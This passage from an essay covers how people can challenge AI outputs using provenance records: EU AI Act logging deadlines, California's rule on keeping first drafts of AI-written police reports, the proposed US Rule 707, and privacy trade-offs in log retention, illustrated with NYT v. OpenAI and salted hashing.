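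The logging duties in Articles 12, 19 and 26 do not apply yet. In July 2026, the EU amended the Act through Regulation 2026/1744, which came into force on the 27th, according to the law firm Cooley. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the amendment postponed chapter III, sections 1 to 3, which contain all three articles, until 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. For systems that serve as safety components in regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems*, which says the delay should give time for technical standards to be ready.

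Article 86's starting date is less clear. The article is in chapter IX, outside the postponed sections, which suggests that it applies from the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026. However, Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, is in section 1 of chapter III, which was postponed. An applicant who asked for an explanation under Article 86 in December 2026 could expect the lender to reply that no system is formally high-risk yet. The GDPR is the safer basis for her request until the end of 2027.

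### Police reports drafted by AI

Police reports are a good test of what a person needs to challenge an output, because the affected person may face prison and the record can be short. Axon, which sells body cameras to police, offers Draft One, a product that drafts a report from the camera's audio. An officer then edits and signs the report. Axon originally designed Draft One not to keep the first draft, so nobody could compare it with the signed report.

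The digital-rights group EFF argued that the technology was "deliberately built to obscure" which parts of a report came from the software. Without a stored draft, an officer questioned in court about a false sentence could blame the AI, and nobody could show otherwise. One argument against storing drafts is that police and prosecutors would have more documents to manage and perhaps hand over, though a defence lawyer would want the drafts kept for the same reason.

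California's governor signed a law on this, SB 524, on 10 October 2025. Its main provisions are in *Penal Code section 13663*. If an officer uses AI to write all or part of an official report, the agency must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the report. It must also keep an audit trail that identifies the person who used the AI and any video or audio footage used to produce the text. The code defines the first draft as the initial text "produced solely by artificial intelligence", so an agency can't satisfy the rule by saving a version that the officer has already corrected.

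The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department's *Law Enforcement use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a policy that applies the law, requires the officer's signature to confirm that the officer has reviewed the report and verified its accuracy. Each page must also carry a notice that AI wrote the report "either fully or in part". The notice is the same whether the software wrote one sentence or all of them, so a defendant would learn very little from it without the draft.

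Suppose that a defendant disputes a sentence in which he admits to pushing someone. The table shows some invented possibilities.

| Footage | First draft | Signed report | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I never pushed him" | He admitted pushing the man | He admitted pushing the man | The AI made an error and the officer missed it |
| "I never pushed him" | He denied pushing the man | He admitted pushing the man | Someone introduced the error after the AI had finished |
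| Inaudible | He denied pushing the man | He admitted pushing the man | The officer may have corrected the draft from memory, or made the admission up |

A defendant who has only the signed report can't tell the three cases apart. Footage would reveal the error in the first two but not its source, so the defence also needs the draft to know what to ask the officer. In the last case, the records show only that the sentence changed, and the court must still decide whether to believe the officer. The defendant doesn't need an expert for any of this, because they can read the draft and the signed report side by side.

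The law requires agencies to keep less than its supporters first proposed. An earlier version would have required them to keep every draft (California Legislature, 2025). Another version reduced this to the first draft but would have required an audit trail showing who made changes, according to the bill-tracking service BillTrack50. Later amendments narrowed the audit trail, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. So if two officers edited a report before one of them signed it, comparing the first draft with the final text would show that a sentence had changed, but the audit trail wouldn't have to show which officer changed it.

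Drafts other than the official report don't count as an officer's statement. This is fair to the officer, who may never have agreed with what the software wrote. It may also make it harder for the defence to present a changed sentence as the officer contradicting himself, although they could still question him about the change.

The California Public Defenders Association, whose members would use the drafts, sponsored the bill. Its director, Kate Chatfield, argued in a California Senate press release that police narratives too often "become the default truth", even when they contain errors. In a different California Legislature analysis, the bill's author presented it as a way to make the process transparent without limiting police use of AI. The Assembly passed it 50 to 17. Police1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing* called California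 the first state to require officers to publicly disclose that use, though EFF had earlier named Utah among the states passing laws on the technology.

After the signing, EFF described the law as the beginning of a long process. A duty to keep drafts doesn't ensure that the defence receives them, so the law's value will depend on whether defence lawyers get the drafts and have time to read them.

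### AI output as evidence in US courts

In court, people often have to challenge someone else's AI output. When an expert witness in a US federal court relies on AI, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the side offering the expert's opinion to show that the opinion is more likely than not the result of sufficient data and reliable methods, reliably applied. The rule doesn't clearly apply when a technician who knows nothing about how a program works just prints out its answer.

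The law professor Jeffrey Bellin argues that no evidence rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty, according to a summary of his article reproduced in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026).

A proposed Rule 707 would close this gap. Its first version applied the tests of Rule 702 to "machine-generated" evidence that a party offers without an expert, if the same conclusion from a person would count as expert testimony. The courts published it for comment in August 2025. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts such rules, received 59 written comments. Three supported the proposal without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it.

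Many objected to the wording. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) pointed out that "machine-generated," taken literally, includes a computer printout. At a hearing of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules in January 2026, a witness argued that courts shouldn't have to translate a vocabulary meant for human experts into one for models and algorithms. The committee's drafting adviser saw a practical difficulty with separate standards, since an expert who relied on AI would have to meet both.

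In May 2026 the committee revised the draft. The new version refers to artificial intelligence instead of machines, requires the party to give notice, and ordinarily requires an expert to prove reliability. In exceptional circumstances, a court could accept other proof, such as convincing tests that show a low rate of error.

The note that accompanies the revised rule matters most for provenance records. Under the note, a court should consider "what records the system keeps, what is deleted", and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output. It should also consider whether the system has passed tests in similar circumstances, whether independent evaluators can access it, and whether the other side has received enough information about how it works. A company that kept no generation evidence would therefore find it harder to get its AI's conclusions admitted.

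But the note doesn't make such records compulsory. It accepts that a party can overcome a lack of explanation by showing how developers trained the system and that it rarely makes mistakes. Like other model-level metadata, an error rate can't show whether the output in a defendant's case is wrong. The defendant's lawyer would need the record of the run to look for a wrong input.

#### Arguments over whether the rule is needed

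Supporters believe the problem already exists. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, told the committee that defenders were seeing such evidence in their cases. She distinguished a program that copies the contents of a phone from an AI tool that searches the copy for patterns and relationships. The copy may not require an expert, but the tool's conclusions are the kind of analysis an expert would normally provide. Andrea Roth, a law professor, added that under the current rules a judge could admit that analysis through an ordinary witness without testing its reliability. The American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed the proposal for a similar reason.

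The Department of Justice would prefer no Rule 707. Its representative, Elizabeth Shapiro, argued that the problem remained hypothetical and that judges could already require an expert under their general powers to manage a trial. She also worried that it would be unclear whether the rule covered common forensic tools that combine AI with other technology. Other critics feared that the rule would legitimise AI evidence presented without an expert, and they wanted an expert in every case.

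Judges may well have the power Shapiro described, but a defendant can't count on every judge to use it. Supporters have the better argument on this point, even if such cases are still rare.

Bellin instead proposes extending the definition of hearsay to include AI statements. Witnesses generally can't repeat in court what another person told them, and the same rule would apply to what an AI told them. Courts could then use the existing hearsay exceptions to decide which AI statements to admit. The committee had considered hearsay a poor fit because the usual remedy is to cross-examine the original speaker, and nobody can cross-examine an AI system.

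Neither approach should prevent the bank's customer from using her screenshot, because she would offer the words "no fee" to prove what the bank told her, not as an expert's opinion on her loan.

The committee did not publish the revised draft for comment, deciding to consult experts first. Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* describes a symposium scheduled for October 2026 on whether the rule is needed. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the wider project. Even if they revive it, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years.

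### When people can't use what they receive

Critics of disclosure object that it moves work from the organisation that made the mistake to the person harmed by it. The bank could send its customer 40 pages of logs and consider its duty done. She would have to find the expired tariff among the hashes, and if she missed it, the bank could say she had had every chance to object.

More information may make errors harder to find. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices with the help of a simple model. Those who could see how the model worked were better at predicting its output, but worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes on unusual apartments. The researchers suspected information overload. People contesting decisions about themselves might have more reason to look carefully than these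 participants did, so the study doesn't show that explanations are useless in an appeal.

Records helped the user at AMD who complained about Claude Code, but that user had an engineer's knowledge and an AI model to do the analysis, and few bank customers have both.

Cost is another barrier. If an expert charged €1,500 to examine the bank's logs, it would not make sense for a customer to pay that to recover €200. But if 300 customers had each lost €200 because of the same wrong answer, one examination could support claims worth €60,000. A consumer group or an ombudsman can therefore use records that would be too expensive for a single customer to have examined. Public defenders play a similar role for people accused of crimes.

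The law can also determine which side has to present evidence first. Under the revised Rule 707, the side that offers AI evidence has to prove that it is reliable. Under the committee's draft Rule 901(c), which covers AI-made forgeries, a party who says that a video is fake must first produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. Only then must the other side prove that the video is more likely than not authentic. The committee wanted to prevent people from delaying trials with a bare accusation. In a survey of federal judges, only 15 of the 931 who replied had encountered such a challenge.

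Shapiro asked how anyone could make that initial showing if the best forgeries are undetectable. The committee's adviser answered that there might be other signs, such as the device the file came from, but the other side often has that device. A challenger who needs evidence before she can request evidence may be unable to pursue the challenge, and the draft puts her at a disadvantage to a party with its own forensic staff.

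In disputes like the bank's, it would be fairer to require little from the customer at the start. She could give the date and say what the assistant told her, and the bank would have to find the run, compare the answer with the tariff and reply in plain language. If the bank had failed to keep a record it was supposed to keep, an ombudsman could accept her account unless there was good reason to doubt it. Some people would make false claims, but for small sums this approach would probably cost less than a forensic dispute over each claim.

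The bank can also act before anyone complains. Once it knows that the index was out of date from 8 to 12 June, it can search its records for every answer based on the 2025 tariff, identify the customers who then repaid a loan, and refund the fee. Those customers wouldn't need to understand the records or know that they had received a wrong answer.

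## Privacy and how long records are kept

The bank can find and refund the other customers who received the wrong answer only if it has kept their conversations, which may contain more than questions about fees. Suppose one customer wrote, "I'm getting divorced and want to repay €20,000 before I move out. Is there a charge?" The divorce doesn't affect the fee, but an exact replay requires every word of the prompt, so a record that allows replay also stores the mention of her divorce.

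### Keeping little or keeping enough

A company can't leak, misuse or hand over text that it has deleted. Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, argues in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* that companies that care about privacy should collect less data and keep it only as long as they need it. The GDPR contains a similar principle and lets people demand erasure, except for data that a company needs for legal claims. Stored text also tends to find new uses. For example, a log that the bank kept for complaints could become evidence in a lawsuit between other people.

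But deletion also protects the company that made the mistake. If the bank deletes conversations after 30 days and the customer doesn't repay her loan until the autumn, the evidence of the wrong answer will be gone before she sees the fee. She might well have preferred the bank to keep the conversation.

Much of the bank's evidence, including the 2025 tariff, the system prompt and the index's update history, contains no personal data, so the bank can keep it for years. The conflict is over her question, the reply and any account details the assistant looked up.

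### Retention periods and zero-retention contracts

A company that rents a model has to consider two sets of records, its own and the provider's. The Decoder reported in 2025 that OpenAI normally deleted user content after 30 days, and Willison gives the same period for the outputs of its API. The 30 days can't have applied to chats that users left in their accounts, since a court later obtained a sample going back to December 2022. Retention periods depend on the product and the contract, and a provider can change them, so the company should save the terms that applied on the date of each run.

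Some business customers have a zero data retention agreement, under which the provider doesn't store their prompts and outputs after returning the response. The bank can still keep its own copy under such an agreement, but it can't ask the provider months later what context the model received. It therefore has to save, during the run, anything it might need later.

### The New York Times v. OpenAI

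The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, alleging that the company had copied millions of its articles. Part of the dispute is about how often ChatGPT reproduces those articles, and the evidence for that is in the ChatGPT conversations of people who have nothing to do with the lawsuit.

In January 2025, the Times and other publishers asked the court to stop OpenAI from deleting its logs. OpenAI replied that it had no existing way to keep only the conversations that referred to their articles. The magistrate judge, Ona Wang, at first refused to make OpenAI keep everything, and asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. On 13 May, *Order* (Wang, 2025) directed OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". According to The Decoder, this included chats that users had already deleted, but not the data of API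 customers with zero-retention agreements.

The duty ended on 26 September 2025. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) still required OpenAI to keep what it had already set aside, except conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. OpenAI also had to keep saving logs from accounts linked to web domains that the publishers had chosen. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) describes the stored data as dating from April to September. The start date is probably a month before the order because chats deleted in mid-April would still have been within their 30-day retention period when the order was issued.

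By then the publishers had asked for 120 million conversations and accepted a sample of 20 million as a first step. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports that OpenAI drew the sample at random from December 2022 to November 2024 and left out business, education and API customers. When the court ordered OpenAI to hand it over, OpenAI (2025) objected that more than 99.99 per cent of the conversations had nothing to do with the publishers' claims. If so, fewer than 2,000 were relevant, but finding them would mean searching the whole sample.

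District judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. He found that Wang had adequately balanced users' privacy against the relevance of the logs, according to MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026). In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, created before the company had a filter to block reproduction of protected text, as Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports.

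In July 2026, the publishers (News Plaintiffs, 2026) asked the court to punish OpenAI for its handling of the evidence. They allege that since the lawsuit began, OpenAI has deleted billions of conversations and made tens of billions more unsearchable by compressing them. They say that it kept deleting conversations after the May 2025 order, and that it replaced about a tenth of the conversations selected for the sample, which left too few in which ChatGPT had retrieved web pages. They also say that OpenAI could search its logs all along, and that by June 2023 it had a collection of 78 million conversations with the identifying details removed. Much of the testimony behind these allegations is blacked out in the public copy of the filing, so outsiders can't check it.

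OpenAI accused the publishers of trying to "rewrite history" and seeking an "end run around proving their case", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). No decision on the sanctions motion had been reported by early December. The court had also not decided the main copyright question by 2 November, when Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026) described the case.

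The dispute is partly about when ordinary deletion becomes destruction of evidence. In US courts, a company has to suspend its usual deletion schedule once it knows the data may matter in a lawsuit. If it loses data it should have kept, the court can order measures to repair the harm to the other side. If it meant to deprive the other side of the data, the court can presume the data were unfavourable to the company. A company that can't find the relevant conversations has to store everyone's to meet this duty, so a searchable log can protect privacy better than an unsearchable one.

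Retained data are useful only if someone can interpret them. According to the News Plaintiffs, OpenAI told them it had no documentation explaining all the fields in its conversation logs.

### Hashes in place of text

When a prompt contains personal data and other people may receive the file, McCarthy-Howe recommends recording a hash of the prompt instead of its text. If someone later produces the text, anyone can hash it and check whether the hashes match.

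A hash can't be reversed, but an outsider can guess the text and check each guess by hashing it. Suppose the bank's prompt always reads "Is there a fee for repaying loan 4821 early?", with a different four-digit number for each customer. There are only 10,000 possible prompts, and a laptop can hash all of them in less than a second. The one that matches reveals the loan number. One of McCarthy-Howe's sample records links to the prompt template next to the hash of the prompt. The link is useful to an auditor, but it would also help an outsider who could open the template, because they would only have to guess the text that filled its gaps.

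The usual remedy is to hash the prompt together with a secret:

stored hash = H(secret, prompt).

The bank could use one secret key for all its records, which is easy to manage. But identical prompts would get identical hashes, and a thief who obtained the key could start guessing at every record. The bank could instead generate a new random value, called a salt, for each record. A 128-bit salt has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, far too many to try. This works only if the bank keeps the salt away from anyone who might guess. If the salt is printed beside the hash, an outsider can include it in each of the 10,000 attempts.

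If the bank loses the salt, nobody can check the hash, even if they have the exact prompt. The bank could also pretend to have lost the salt. It would be safer to include the salt for the reply in the customer's emailed receipt.

### Erasing an entry from a log that nobody can edit

Deleting an old entry from a hash chain breaks every check after it. The bank can instead encrypt each entry before adding it to the chain and store the keys separately. Deleting the keys to the customer's conversation then makes it unreadable without damaging the rest of the audit trail.

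The toy chain reduced the entry for 10 June to 25, the year of the tariff. Suppose the software picks a random key, 38, adds it to 25 and puts the result, 63, in the chain. The bank reads the entry by subtracting 38 and erases it by destroying the key. The 63 stays in the chain, so all the later hashes still match, but without the key 63 could stand for any year.

In this toy version, a dishonest bank could lie about the key before deleting it. If the bank told an auditor that the key was 37, the entry would decrypt to 26, the year of the right tariff. Real encryption makes this much harder, and including a hash of the key in the original entry would let the auditor detect a false key. Real keys are long and random, so an outsider couldn't guess the key from its hash.

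Destroying a key erases only the data encrypted with it. The customer's words may survive in a cache, an employee's email or the provider's logs, and the time and her customer number may never have been encrypted. A backup may contain the key, and the bank can't prove that it has destroyed every copy. If the bank uses one key per customer, it can erase all her encrypted records at once, but it can't erase one conversation while keeping another that she is complaining about.

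### Redaction, tiered access and sampling

Redaction removes the personal details and keeps the rest, but it can easily remove too much. An AI tool made more than 19 billion redactions, over a thousand per conversation, in the first version of the sample that OpenAI delivered, and Wang called the result "unusable". The News Plaintiffs say even a later version hid some of their names and web domains, which made it harder to search for their articles. Software that removed every date and amount from the bank's record would remove "2025" from the tariff. Redaction can also remove too little. If the customer had mentioned her village, her job and her divorce, her neighbours could recognise her even with her name removed.

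Tiered access keeps the full text but limits who can read it. At the bank, complaints staff might see only the reply and the tariff, an auditor might see the full context without the customer's name, and an ombudsman might see everything. Tiered access makes investigations slower, as Anthropic found in 2025 when its privacy controls kept its engineers from seeing the conversations they needed. The organisation that controls access also gains some control over the investigation. The publishers had to inspect OpenAI's training data in a single room in San Francisco, on laptops that OpenAI supplied. They complained of nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week, and later told the court that OpenAI's engineers had erased their programs and search results from one of the machines.

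Sampling keeps a random share of conversations in full and deletes the others. If the bank kept 1 per cent and 300 customers had received the wrong answer, the chance that it had saved at least one of those conversations would be 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. The bank could probably detect the fault, but there would be only a 1 per cent chance that it had kept any particular customer's conversation.

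A larger sample doesn't help much if the missing records differ from the rest. If 2,000 of the 20 million ChatGPT conversations were relevant, the estimated rate would have a margin of error of about 4 per cent of its value, compared with about 2 per cent for a sample of 120 million. Neither margin includes error caused by the replaced conversations. If the publishers are right that these were more likely to involve retrieved web pages, a sample of either size would understate how often ChatGPT retrieved such pages.

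### A complaint after the text is gone

Suppose the bank deletes the text of conversations after six months, the minimum that the AI Act will set for the logs of high-risk systems. The customer asked her question on 10 June 2026, so the bank deletes her conversation on 10 December. She repays in January 2027, receives the bill for €200 and complains. The bank still has the time of the run and some salted hashes, which it anchored in June. The result depends on what it hashed and whether it kept the salts.

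| What the bank kept | What the customer has | What an ombudsman can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Salts, and a separate hash for each part of the run | An exact copy of the reply | The reply matches the bank's record, and it came from a run with the 2025 tariff |
| Salts, and a separate hash for each part of the run | Only her memory | The 2025 tariff was in the context, and possibly the exact reply |
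| Salts, and one hash of the whole run | Only her memory | Very little, unless someone can reconstruct the run word for word |
| Hashes without salts | Either | Some record existed in June |

Separate hashes help because the bank still has its old tariffs. It can hash the relevant passage from the 2025 and 2026 versions with the stored salt and see which one matches. A match with the 2025 version would support the customer's account, even though nobody can read her conversation with the assistant.

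The bank can also try to recover the reply by guessing. Its assistant's answers about fees are short and repetitive, so a list of 10,000 likely sentences might include "Early repayment carries no fee." A match would be strong evidence, but a failure to match would prove nothing, because the real reply might differ from the closest guess by a single space. A reply that the customer types out from a screenshot could also fail to match because of one wrong line break.

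This kind of recovery helps the customer, but it also means that the bank hadn't fully erased her conversation. Anyone at the bank with access to the salts could test guesses about other customers too. The salts therefore need their own deletion date, later than the text's. Once they are gone, the ombudsman has only her word, the tariffs and the dates when the bank updated its index. Deletion after her complaint would be a good reason to assume that the bank was hiding something, but deletion on a fixed schedule before anyone had complained would not.

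The bank could have avoided the problem by exempting the answers it gave about loan fees between 8 and 12 June from the six-month limit as soon as staff found that the index had been out of date. It would have kept a few hundred conversations longer, including the customer's, and let the rest expire on time.
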